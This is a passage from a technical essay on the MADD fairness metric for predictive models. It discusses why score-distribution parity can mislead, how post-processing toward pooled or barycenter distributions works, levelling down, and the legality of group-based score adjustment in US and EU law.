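All three measures put the groups in the same order from best to worst. But high accuracy is good and high error rates are bad, and the published formula does not reverse either one to make them comparable. Applied to this table as written, the formula gives an index of 0.91, because it counts the group's having both the highest accuracy and the lowest error rates as a conflict. The index falls to 0.02 if we first replace accuracy with the share of wrong decisions. The same mistake could account for much of the disagreement that Alsayed reports, including his finding that the disagreement in rankings stays constant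 across thresholds.

The figures in the table are also inconsistent with one another. If a model is wrong on 5% of pairs of different people and 3% of pairs of the same person, its accuracy must be between 95% and 97%, not 90%.

Alsayed's framework includes the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores, but he left it out of the index because its scale and interpretation differ from those of the error rates. The index therefore provides no evidence on whether metrics that compare score distributions agree with those that compare errors.

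## What the metrics cannot tell: real differences, misjudged people and hidden subgroups

In course BBB, the logistic regression had a MADD of 1.85 for poverty, so its scores for students from more and less deprived areas hardly overlapped. The two groups may really have had different chances of passing, so this gap alone does not show that the model is wrong. A model with a MADD of 0 gives both groups the same distribution of scores, but it can still be much less accurate for one of them.

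### The smallest MADD an accurate model can have

Suppose that 50% of one group of students pass and 70% of another. If a model's scores are calibrated within each group, each group's mean score equals its base rate, so the means are 0.5 and 0.7. MADD is at least twice the difference in means, apart from estimation error. With base rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, every calibrated model therefore has

$$\text{MADD} \geq 2\,|p_0 - p_1| = 2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$$

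The table compares four models for these two groups. The first three are calibrated.

| Model | Scores in the first group | Scores in the second group | MADD | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 50% at 0, 50% at 1 | 30% at 0, 70% at 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Two scores | 60% at 0.3, 40% at 0.8 | 20% at 0.3, 80% at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Group average | All at 0.5 | All at 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 |
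| Same score for everyone | All at 0.6 | All at 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect predictor has the lowest MADD that a calibrated model can have here. The group-average model uses only a student's group, and its MADD is 2, the maximum. For all three calibrated models, the Wasserstein distance equals the mean gap, so it is the same.

The last model cannot tell students apart, and it is too optimistic about the first group and too pessimistic about the second. Yet someone choosing a model by MADD alone would prefer it to the perfect predictor. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise this objection to demographic parity and write that perfect predictions "can hardly be considered discriminatory".

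An auditor who trusts the labels can publish the base rates next to MADD, so that readers can compare MADD with its minimum. A value above the minimum is not by itself evidence of a fault. For example, the two-score model's MADD is 0.4 above the minimum, but the model may be the best that anyone can build from the available features.

A gap in decision rates also has a practical meaning, whether or not the model is at fault. It equals the change in the overall rate of positive decisions if the population shifts entirely from one group to the other, as Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) show in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. With the perfect predictor, the university would predict a pass for 54% of its students if a fifth of them belonged to the second group, and for 62% if three fifths did. Taturyan and colleagues call a model fair if this rate stays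 the same when the mix of groups changes. But the real pass rate would also rise from 54% to 62%, so a model that met this definition would predict the wrong number of passes for at least one of these populations.

### Groups with different risks

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that differences between score distributions are normal. They define a person's true risk as the probability of the outcome given the features that the model uses. Whichever features those are, a group's average true risk equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions. In Broward County, Florida, the data suggest that police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. Calibrated predictions of these rearrests would have a MADD of at least 0.18 between the two groups.

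The features determine how far the risks spread around the average. Two groups with the same base rate can therefore have different distributions, as in the earlier example of students whose clicks did not help predict their results.

Switching to error rates does not avoid the problem. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-score model wrongly predicts a pass for 16% of the students who fail in the first group and 53% in the second, although its scores are calibrated in both. The rates differ because the second group has more students at 0.8, and a fifth of the students at that score fail. ABROCA is also above 0, at 0.11.

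Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold. An auditor can see there whether everyone faces the same standard, but error rates also depend on how many people are far from it. Their own model of violent rearrest in Broward County ranked defendants about equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but it had a much higher false-positive rate for black defendants.

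They would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. Suppose the best threshold for detaining a defendant before trial is a risk of 25%. In their data, the best way to detain equal shares of both groups would be to use a threshold of 16% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The paper prints these two numbers swapped, which contradicts its own explanation.) A court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 30% risk. They argue that this could hurt both groups, since much of the extra violent crime would affect black communities.

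The journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) concludes more broadly that formal fairness definitions typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies. Roughly, this means the decision-maker could have chosen another policy that was better on all counts.

These arguments are mainly about forcing groups to match, but they are also reasons not to treat MADD as a measure of how unfair a model is. Verger and colleagues treat it that way when they write that a model is fairer the closer its MADD is to 0.

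Fair treatment permits a larger gap between groups when the groups differ more. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues prove this for decisions that involve chance. They assume an agreed distance between any two people, from 0 if they are alike in the relevant respect to 1 if they are completely different. Two people's chances of a positive decision may differ by no more than this distance. Under this rule, the largest possible difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions is the Wasserstein distance between the groups, calculated from the agreed distance.

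The rule therefore guarantees nearly equal rates if the two groups contain similarly qualified people, but allows a gap if they don't. The dispute is then about who counts as similar to whom. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the distance used to measure similarity is one of the hardest parts of their approach.

### When the base rates are in doubt

The points above rely on base rates that may reflect faulty measurement or past injustice, which is the argument for leaving out the labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that biased labels are "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Their Broward County figures count arrests rather than crimes, so biased policing could make a model underestimate the risk of white defendants relative to others.

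Researchers can sometimes check the labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research that compared arrests for violent offenses with victims' reports and with what people said about their own offending, and found a similar racial distribution in all three. Drug arrests are less reliable, because police are more likely to arrest black and Hispanic people than white people who commit the same drug offenses. The problem is smaller for a lender, because a missed payment is the event it wants to predict.

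Such checks test for errors in measurement, not for injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helped to produce the difference in reoffending but deny that this makes the risk estimates inaccurate. Hertweck and colleagues would call this "life's bias", where the records are accurate but the right decision is still unsettled. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends statistical parity when the label is unreliable and calls it misleading when base rates differ, but an auditor often cannot tell which case applies.

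An accurate difference can also help someone discriminate. Dwork and colleagues describe a lender that advertises a good loan to people with high credit scores and a worse one to people with low scores. In their example, a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and 90% of its members see the worse advertisement, compared with 10% of everyone else. A hostile lender can replace the worse advertisement with an offensive one, which drives away most of the minority and few other customers. MADD between the two groups, calculated from which advertisement they see, would be 1.6. An auditor has reason to worry about this difference even if every credit score is accurate.

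People's judgments of fairness also seem to depend on the cause of a difference. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection models for two racial groups. When separate models for each group were equally accurate, or the question gave no accuracy figures for them, participants favored a joint model that was equally accurate for both groups. When the separate models were, say, 95% and 85% accurate, participants often thought a joint model was fairer if it kept that difference.

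The study varied accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about score distributions. Many of its participants came from a university's computing department or from data science groups. It is also unclear how the amount of training data affected their views. According to the abstract, participants were more accepting of differences that matched data imbalances, but according to the introduction, they were less accepting of differences caused by imbalanced data collection.

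### Identical scores that are useless for one group

Dwork and colleagues use the total variation distance to measure departures from statistical parity. When the outcomes are scores, this distance is half of MADD, so their objections to parity apply directly to MADD, as shuffling some scores shows.

Suppose groups H and J each contain 100 students, of whom 60 pass. A model gives half of each group a score of 0.9 and half a score of 0.3, and in both groups 90% of the students at 0.9 pass and 30% of those at 0.3. Somebody then shuffles the scores within group J, so that each student gets the score of a random member of the group. On average, the results are these:

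| | Group H | Group J, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a score of 0.9 | 50, of whom 45 pass | 50, of whom 30 pass |
| Students with a score of 0.3 | 50, of whom 15 pass | 50, of whom 30 pass |
| Passing students with a score of 0.9 | 75% | 50% |
| Failing students with a score of 0.9 | 12.5% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.5 |

Shuffling does not change how many students have each score, so MADD, the Wasserstein distance and the largest cumulative gap are all still 0. But in group H, a tutor who helps the students with a score of 0.3 would mostly reach students who are going to fail, while in group J the tutor would be choosing at random.

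The problem is easy to detect with labels. Separation fails, because MADD is 0.5 among the students who pass and 0.75 among those who fail. ABROCA is 0.31. Group J's scores are also no longer calibrated, because 60% of its students pass at each of the two scores.

MADD can be 0 even when scores are worse than random. Dwork and colleagues imagine two cultures. In one, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, and in the other it is the reverse. An organization that looks for talent among economics graduates could choose the same share of each group but pick the wrong people from one of them. If the model reversed the scores in group J in the same way, only 15 of the 50 students with a score of 0.9 would pass, compared with 45 of the 50 with a score of 0.3, and ABROCA would double to 0.625.

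Even if nobody shuffles scores on purpose, a model can select qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another because it had little training data on the second, as Hardt and colleagues point out. A decision-maker can also do this deliberately. The one in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), like the employer mentioned earlier, chooses carefully in one group and at random in the other when deciding which defendants to release. According to *Fairness Through Awareness*, something similar apparently happens in hiring, where auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether these are the best ones.

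Even without any randomness, the same score can also mean different risks for different groups. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel. If women and men had the same distribution of scores, MADD would be 0. But a court that used the same threshold for both would detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than some of the men it released.

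Separation has a similar weakness. If the model shuffled the scores in both groups, their error rates would be equal again and ABROCA would be 0. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant prediction always satisfies equalized odds, their version of separation for decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred their model's predictions for black defendants by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score, until the false-positive rates of black and white defendants matched. By then the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. A comparison of errors should therefore also report how well the model performs for each group.

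### Subgroups that cancel out

Two attributes can each show no difference in scores when checked separately, even when scores differ greatly between groups defined by both attributes. In this example, each of 1,000 students has a score of either 0.4 or 0.8, and the table gives the number of students with 0.8.

| | No disability | Disability | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 243 of 450 (54%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
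| Men | 207 of 450 (46%) | 43 of 50 (86%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| All | 450 of 900 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

MADD is 0 between women and men, and 0 between students with and without a disability. Among students with a disability, however, it is 1.44 between women and men. The overall MADD for gender is still 0 because a gap of eight percentage points among the 900 students without a disability balances an opposite gap of 72 points among the 100 with one.

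Researchers call discrimination against people who combine several characteristics intersectional. Verger and colleagues built MADD for one attribute with two categories at a time, so it would not detect such discrimination unless the auditor defined the smaller groups. In the follow-up, they call extending MADD to combinations of attributes crucial, but leave it to future work.

The MADD formula works for any two groups, including women with a disability and everyone else, but some groups are too small for a reliable comparison. Gender, poverty and disability combined make eight groups and 28 pairs. If gender and disability were unrelated in course BBB, only about 16 of the 1,590 students in the test data would be men with a declared disability. The formula for the chance level gives a MADD of about 0.6 with just ten bins when these 16 students are compared with all the others, even if the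 model does not distinguish between them. Splitting the 16 by poverty would leave groups of seven and nine.

The relevant subgroup may also be unrelated to a second sensitive attribute. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that shows an advertisement to members of one group who are likely to want the product and members of another who are very unlikely to want it. Equal shares of both groups see it, but nearly everyone who responds belongs to the first group. An auditor who knew only each person's group and whether they had seen the advertisement would find nothing wrong.

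### Similar scores reached through different features

A model can also arrive at the same scores for two groups in different ways. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a doctoral thesis by Carlos Mougan, proposes a criterion for this called equal treatment. (Verger and colleagues use "unequal treatment" for something else, a gap between mean scores.) The criterion uses feature attributions, which measure how much each feature raised or lowered a person's score. A person's Shapley values, a common kind of attribution, add up to the difference between that person's score and the average score.

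Suppose that half the students in each group have a predicted probability of 0.7 and half have 0.3, so the average is 0.5. In one group, clicks on the course material account for the whole difference, adding 0.2 for active students and subtracting 0.2 for the others. In the other group, clicks contribute nothing, and previous education adds or subtracts the 0.2. MADD is 0 because the two groups have the same distribution of probabilities, but anyone who saw the attributions could tell which group a student belonged to.

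Equal treatment requires the attributions to have the same distribution in both groups. To test this, Mougan trains a second classifier to predict people's group from their attributions and measures its AUC. An AUC of 0.5 means the attributions contain no usable information about the group. In the example, the AUC would be 1. Since Shapley values add up to the score (apart from a constant), groups with identical distributions of attributions also have identical distributions of scores. The reverse is not true, as the example shows, so equal treatment is stricter than independence.

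The difference can matter to students, because those in the first group can click more next month, while those in the second cannot change their earlier schooling. But it is not always a fault for a model to reach its scores in different ways for different groups. Police arrest black people more often for the same drug offenses, so Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that a model for predicting violence might need to give past drug arrests less weight for black defendants. This correction would make the predictions more accurate but could also make the model violate equal treatment. Like MADD, the test for equal treatment uses no labels, so its result alone does not show whether a difference in attributions corrects a bias or introduces one.

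### How much the defenders' reply answers

Verger and colleagues distrust the labels and recommend MADD only for models that already predict well. They present it as a complement to an analysis of predictive performance, not as a complete test. The follow-up paper also warns that no metric should be the only way to assess a system's fairness, and points to algorithmic impact assessments, which are repeated reviews of a system's effects on society.

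This is a good reply to the objection about constant scores if the developer uses a suitable measure of performance. In a course that 95% of students pass, a model that gives everyone a score of 0.95 has 95% accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, but its AUC is only 0.5 because its scores do not separate students who pass from those who fail.

Shuffled scores are harder to detect when the affected group is small. Suppose group H made up 91.2% of the students and group J 8.8%, the same shares as students without and with a declared disability in BBB. At a threshold of 0.5, the model's predictions would be correct for about 80% of group H and 50% of group J, or 77% of all students. Predicting a pass for everyone would be correct for only 60%. The model would therefore seem to predict well, and its MADD would be 0. Only checking each group separately, or comparing the groups with a measure such as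 ABROCA, would show that the scores in group J were useless, and even that evidence could be uncertain with so few students in the group.

The reply does not settle whether a difference is real. Its two parts also conflict, because a developer who distrusts the labels cannot rely on them to confirm that a model predicts well. The model that copied the harsh examiners, for example, made no errors when judged against their marks. One option is to get better labels for a sample. A university could ask new examiners to mark several hundred anonymous scripts from both groups, then use the new marks to estimate the base rates and check the model.

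Adding performance measures does not solve the problem of subgroups either, because differences between subgroups can also cancel out in these measures when an auditor looks at one attribute at a time. She has to calculate both MADD and performance for the combinations of attributes that matter, and collect more data where the groups are too small. Even with excellent labels and thousands of students, she could fail to notice that groups get similar scores through different features, unless she also examined how the model uses its inputs.

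## Adjusting scores until the distributions match

A developer who finds a large MADD can adjust the scores until it falls. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) regard parity measures as useful warnings that a system treats groups differently, but see serious problems with using them to choose which model to deploy. They cite Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a developer adjusts the scores to make MADD 0, the result shows only that the adjustment worked, not that the old scores were unfair or that the new ones serve anyone better.

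### Moving both groups toward the pooled distribution

The follow-up paper on MADD includes a method for reducing it. Verger and colleagues change a finished model's scores without retraining the model, which researchers call post-processing. Their target is the pooled distribution, meaning the scores of everyone in both groups together. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how far each group moves toward it. If $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the groups' densities and $f$ is the pooled density, the new densities are

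$$\tilde f_0 = (1-\lambda) f_0 + \lambda f, \qquad \tilde f_1 = (1-\lambda) f_1 + \lambda f$$

With $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\lambda = 1$ both groups have the pooled distribution. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the pooled part:

$$\tilde f_0 - \tilde f_1 = (1-\lambda)(f_0 - f_1)$$

The difference in height shrinks by the same factor everywhere, so MADD falls to $(1-\lambda)$ times its old value. The Wasserstein-1 distance, the largest cumulative gap and the mean gap also shrink by this factor, because the cumulative curves mix in the same way. In a real sample the rule is approximate, but it becomes more accurate as the sample grows.

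These equations determine how many students should have each score, but not which students. The method therefore keeps everybody's rank within their own group. For a student in the first group with score $R$, the new score is

$$\tilde R = \tilde F_0^{-1}\big(F_0(R)\big)$$

$F_0(R)$ is her rank, the share of her group with a score at or below hers. $\tilde F_0^{-1}$ gives the score at that rank in the new distribution. The table shows the result for groups A and B, assuming the groups are the same size.

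| Score | A | B | A, $\lambda = 0.5$ | B, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Both, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| MADD | 0.8 | | 0.4 | | 0 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the score of the person at rank 60% in A rises from 0.5 to 0.7, because 50% of the pooled group scores at most 0.5 and 80% scores at most 0.7. The score of the person at rank 75% in B falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Scores rise by 0.2 for 45% of A's members and fall by 0.2 for 45% of B's.

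Half of A's members with a score of 0.5 move up to 0.7 and the other half stay, although the model gave them all the same score. Somebody has to break such ties, for example at random. Ties are rare with continuous scores but common with decision trees.

Verger and colleagues chose the pooled distribution because, if a model predicts well, its overall distribution should be close to the true one. The adjustment preserves this distribution for every $\lambda$, so the total number of positive decisions at any threshold stays the same. At a threshold of 0.6, A's decision rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and B's falls from 0.7 to 0.5. But if the model predicts well within each group, each group's original distribution was also close to its true one, and the adjustment moves it further away.

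### What the adjustment achieved

Verger and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that minimized the average of two numbers, the error rate and half of MADD. They tested the method on simulated scores for 10,000 people in each group and then on the poverty groups in course BBB.

| | Half of MADD | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.598 to 0.063 | 0.361 to 0.390 |
| About 700 students | 0.431 to 0.158 | 0.332 to 0.336 |

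In the simulation, they drew each label at random according to the score, so the original scores were calibrated. The best $\lambda$ was 0.970, which makes the distributions match almost completely. They report a loss of about 8% of accuracy, but accuracy fell from 63.9% to 61.0%, and it was the error rate that rose by 8%. The high $\lambda$ also reflects their decision to give half of MADD and the error rate equal weight. Half of MADD could fall by more than 50 percentage points while the error rate rose by only three, so equal weighting was bound to favor nearly complete matching.

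The result for real students looks better, since the error rate hardly changed, but it is less certain. With so few students, the results fluctuated as $\lambda$ varied, and the researchers doubted that their choice of 0.798 was the best. The figures come from the same students used to choose $\lambda$, not from the separate test set. The two final figures also average 0.247, while the paper gives a minimum of 0.241, so the figures and the minimum probably come from different values of $\lambda$.

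A more basic problem is that the model predicted poorly even before the adjustment. It misclassified 33% of the students, while predicting a pass for everyone would have misclassified roughly 30%. Its starting MADD of 0.86 and its poor accuracy both resemble those of naive Bayes rather than those of the logistic regression with a MADD of 1.85. The experiment therefore does not show how much accuracy a model that predicts well would lose from the adjustment.

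### Moving scores as little as possible

The pooled distribution is only one possible target. Jiang and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein-1 barycenter changes the fewest decisions on average if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. This barycenter is the distribution with the smallest average distance from the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. When A and B are equally large, the pooled distribution does just as well, and either target changes 9% of decisions.

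The two targets differ when the groups are unequal in size. We calculate that the Wasserstein-1 barycenter of two groups is the larger group's distribution, because moving only the smaller group affects the fewest people. If 90% of people were in A and 10% in B, moving B's scores to match A's would change 1.8% of decisions, and moving both groups to the pooled distribution would change 3.2%. But the first option makes the majority the standard for everyone, which MADD was designed to avoid.

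A barycenter based on the Wasserstein-2 distance lies between the groups. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, give a formula for it. It takes a person's rank, finds the score at that rank in every group, and averages these scores, weighted by group size:

$$\tilde R = \sum_s p_s\, F_s^{-1}\big(F_a(R)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the person's own group and $p_s$ is the share of people in group $s$. At rank 60% the scores are 0.5 in A and 0.7 in B, so both people get 0.6. At rank 75% they are 0.7 and 0.9, so both get 0.8. If the original scores are the best possible predictions, this target adds the smallest squared error of any target that makes the distributions identical. For A and B it adds 0.009, compared with 0.018 for the pooled distribution. The target also leaves the overall mean score unchanged, which matters to a company that uses the scores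 to set wages within a fixed budget.

Hu and colleagues also allow the change to happen in steps, so that a company can phase in new wages over several years. Each step moves every score part of the way to its target. When the scores are halfway to their targets, the Wasserstein-1 distance between A and B has fallen from 0.18 to 0.09. But with narrow bins, MADD has risen from 0.8 to 1.8, because the only score the groups now share is 0.9. A's members score 0.15, 0.35, 0.55, 0.75 or 0.9, and B's score 0.25, 0.45, 0.65, 0.85 or 0.9. A developer who watched only MADD would think that the change was moving the groups further apart.

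*Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) reports that in French motor insurance data, the average predicted chance of a claim was 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women. Raising women's premiums by 5.8% and lowering men's by 3% would equalize the averages but leave other differences between the distributions, so the paper recommends using a barycenter instead. Both methods still use a customer's gender to set the price.

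Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, starts from the best ordinary regression and adjusts its output, so developers can improve the ordinary model separately. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a barycenter method from 2023 that handles several groups and several classes. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses a separate barycenter for each value of another variable. A university could use this method to match the scores of women and men with the same previous education, without requiring the scores to match overall.

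Other methods repair the input data before training. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares several of them by training a logistic regression on the repaired data. Methods that worked directly with the data points tended to remove more of the gap in decisions between groups than those based on neural networks, but also to lose more accuracy.

### Penalties during training

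A developer can also train the model to keep the distributions close. Jiang and colleagues add the groups' distances from the barycenter to the quantity that a logistic regression minimizes. One version does not take the sensitive attribute as an input, so it needs each person's group only during training.

They compared these methods on the Adult income data, with four groups defined by race and gender, and on data about American communities, where the model predicts which are in the top 30% for crime. The distances in the table are sums over all pairs of groups.

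| Method | Adult: error | Adult: distance | Crime: error | Crime: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.142 | 0.806 | 0.116 | 7.649 |
| Scores moved to the barycenter | 0.174 | 0.042 | 0.321 | 0.680 |
| Scores moved to the pooled distribution | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.321 | 0.822 |
| Penalty, group is an input | 0.199 | 0.044 | 0.313 | 0.039 |
| Penalty, group is not an input | 0.230 | 0.023 | 0.313 | 0.051 |

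On the Adult data, adjusting the scores after training removed more than 90% of the distance between the groups' score distributions and raised the error by two or three percentage points. Moving the scores to the pooled distribution, which is MADD's target, worked about as well as moving them to the barycenter. Both penalties reduced accuracy more at this threshold.

The crime results are much worse. All four adjusted models were no more accurate than calling every community low-crime, which would be wrong about 30% of the time. The penalized models had no gap in decision rates at a threshold of 0.5, probably because they made the same decision about nearly every community.

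Researchers disagree about how large the trade-off between fairness and utility usually is. In *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) cite one study that found it minimal in practice and others that question whether it exists. They note that such studies often concern error rates or calibration rather than matching distributions. Their statistical test lets an auditor set both a maximum for the average gap in decision rates and a minimum for the benefit the decisions produce.

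### Scores with a different meaning in each group

When base rates differ, matching the distributions makes calibrated scores uncalibrated. Suppose the original scores of A and B were calibrated. After the adjustment with $\lambda = 1$, two thirds of A's members at 0.7 originally scored 0.5 and the rest scored 0.7, so 57% of them pass. Two thirds of B's members at 0.7 originally scored 0.7 and the rest scored 0.9, so 77% pass. A tutor who reads 0.7 as a 70% chance of passing would overestimate the chance for A's members and underestimate it for B's.

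The university could keep the original scores for the tutor and use the adjusted ones only for admissions. A defender of the adjustment could also argue that calibration to biased labels, such as the harsh examiners' marks, is not worth preserving. This argument works only if the bias is about as large as the gap that the adjustment removes.

Raising a group's scores can also hurt its members. If the university offers extra help to everyone below 0.6, a fifth of group A loses that help when its scores rise from 0.5 to 0.7, even though these students still have only a 50% chance of passing. A fifth of group B gains the help despite having a 70% chance of passing.

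### Levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues object that developers often achieve equality by "levelling down", which means making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. In their example, a system for predicting lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first relabel Black patients with uncertain predictions as high-risk, which finds more cancers. When going further would reduce accuracy too much, they relabel some white patients as low-risk to close the remaining gap. This last step leaves more white patients with cancer without follow-up and doesn't help any Black patients.

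This happens because parity requires equal rates of positive decisions but does not specify how high they should be. Developers usually choose the most accurate way to reach parity, which is to change uncertain decisions in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples from two common fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, with small changes to the Fairlearn code. In both examples, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the other group's fell. A report that gives only the difference between the rates does not show that the other group's rate fell.

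Moving the scores of A and B to their Wasserstein-2 barycenter affects their decision rates differently depending on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, A's rate stays at 0.3 and B's falls from 0.7 to 0.3, which is pure levelling down. At 0.55, B's rate stays at 0.7 and A's rises from 0.3 to 0.7. MADD is 0 after the adjustment in both cases.

When a university has a fixed number of places, giving more to group A leaves fewer for group B, so losses are harder to avoid. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an unfair advantage in competition for a limited resource. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) explains that institutions don't select everyone, even if people are harmed by not being selected, because their resources are limited. MADD's adjustment suits such cases fairly well because it keeps the total number of positive decisions the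 same, but it suits cancer screening badly if the hospital has the resources to screen more people.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose levelling up instead, by requiring a minimum rate for every group. On the Adult data, raising the minimum brought women's rate of positive decisions up to men's without lowering men's. This typically reduces accuracy more than ordinary parity does, and somebody has to pay for the extra positive decisions. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, can combine parity with a rule against levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equal benefits for the groups, provided that neither loses from the requirement. If the number of places is fixed and the groups start out unequal, no adjustment can meet both conditions. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) adds that levelling up does not settle what the minimum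 should apply to, such as decision rates or accuracy.

Levelling down also occurs outside experiments. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities such as housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system improved results on the settlement's measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements. The measures did not require the total number of people reached to stay the same.

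### Is it legal to adjust scores by group?

MADD's adjustment and the barycenter methods require each person's group membership to set the score. With $\lambda = 1$ and a threshold of 0.6, an applicant at rank 60% in group A is accepted because their score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while an applicant at rank 40% in group B is rejected because their score falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Without the adjustment, these decisions would be reversed.

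Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred American employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A classifier that scores job applicants would probably count as such a test. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-based affirmative action in university admissions.

Title VII has also pushed employers to reduce gaps, because a neutral practice that disadvantages one group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it (disparate-impact liability). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion that only irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job can create such liability. According to the National Law Review, under the opinion disparate impact can serve only as evidence of intentional discrimination.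 L&E Global, an alliance of employment law firms, notes that the opinion does not deal with age discrimination.

SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, says the opinion does not bind federal courts or change the statute. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. New York City's audit law still requires employers to measure gaps between groups, but Title VII bars them from adjusting test scores to close gaps between races or sexes.

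European Union law has no equally specific ban, but it prohibits treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic. It allows exceptions for "positive action", measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) explain that the EU's Court of Justice had interpreted these exceptions narrowly. In *Kalanke*, the court rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall*, it accepted priority for equally qualified women because the employer considered each candidate individually and could make exceptions. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a policy of hiring a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

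Weerts and colleagues conclude that adjusting scores would probably be unlawful if courts treated it as a quota. MADD's method is automatic and can put a lower-scoring applicant ahead of a higher-scoring one, so it resembles the policies that the court rejected. But Weerts and colleagues argue that many adjustments correct discrimination by the model and should not count as positive action. The developers of Breeze, a dating app, asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute judged that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had to take measures.

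This argument is strongest when a developer can show that the original scores underestimated one group. An employer would find the same adjustment much harder to defend if the original scores accurately reflected a difference in qualifications. A model trained with a penalty, but without group membership as an input, treats two applicants with the same features the same way. But the developer still used people's groups to design the model, so a court could ask why the developer wanted the distributions to match.
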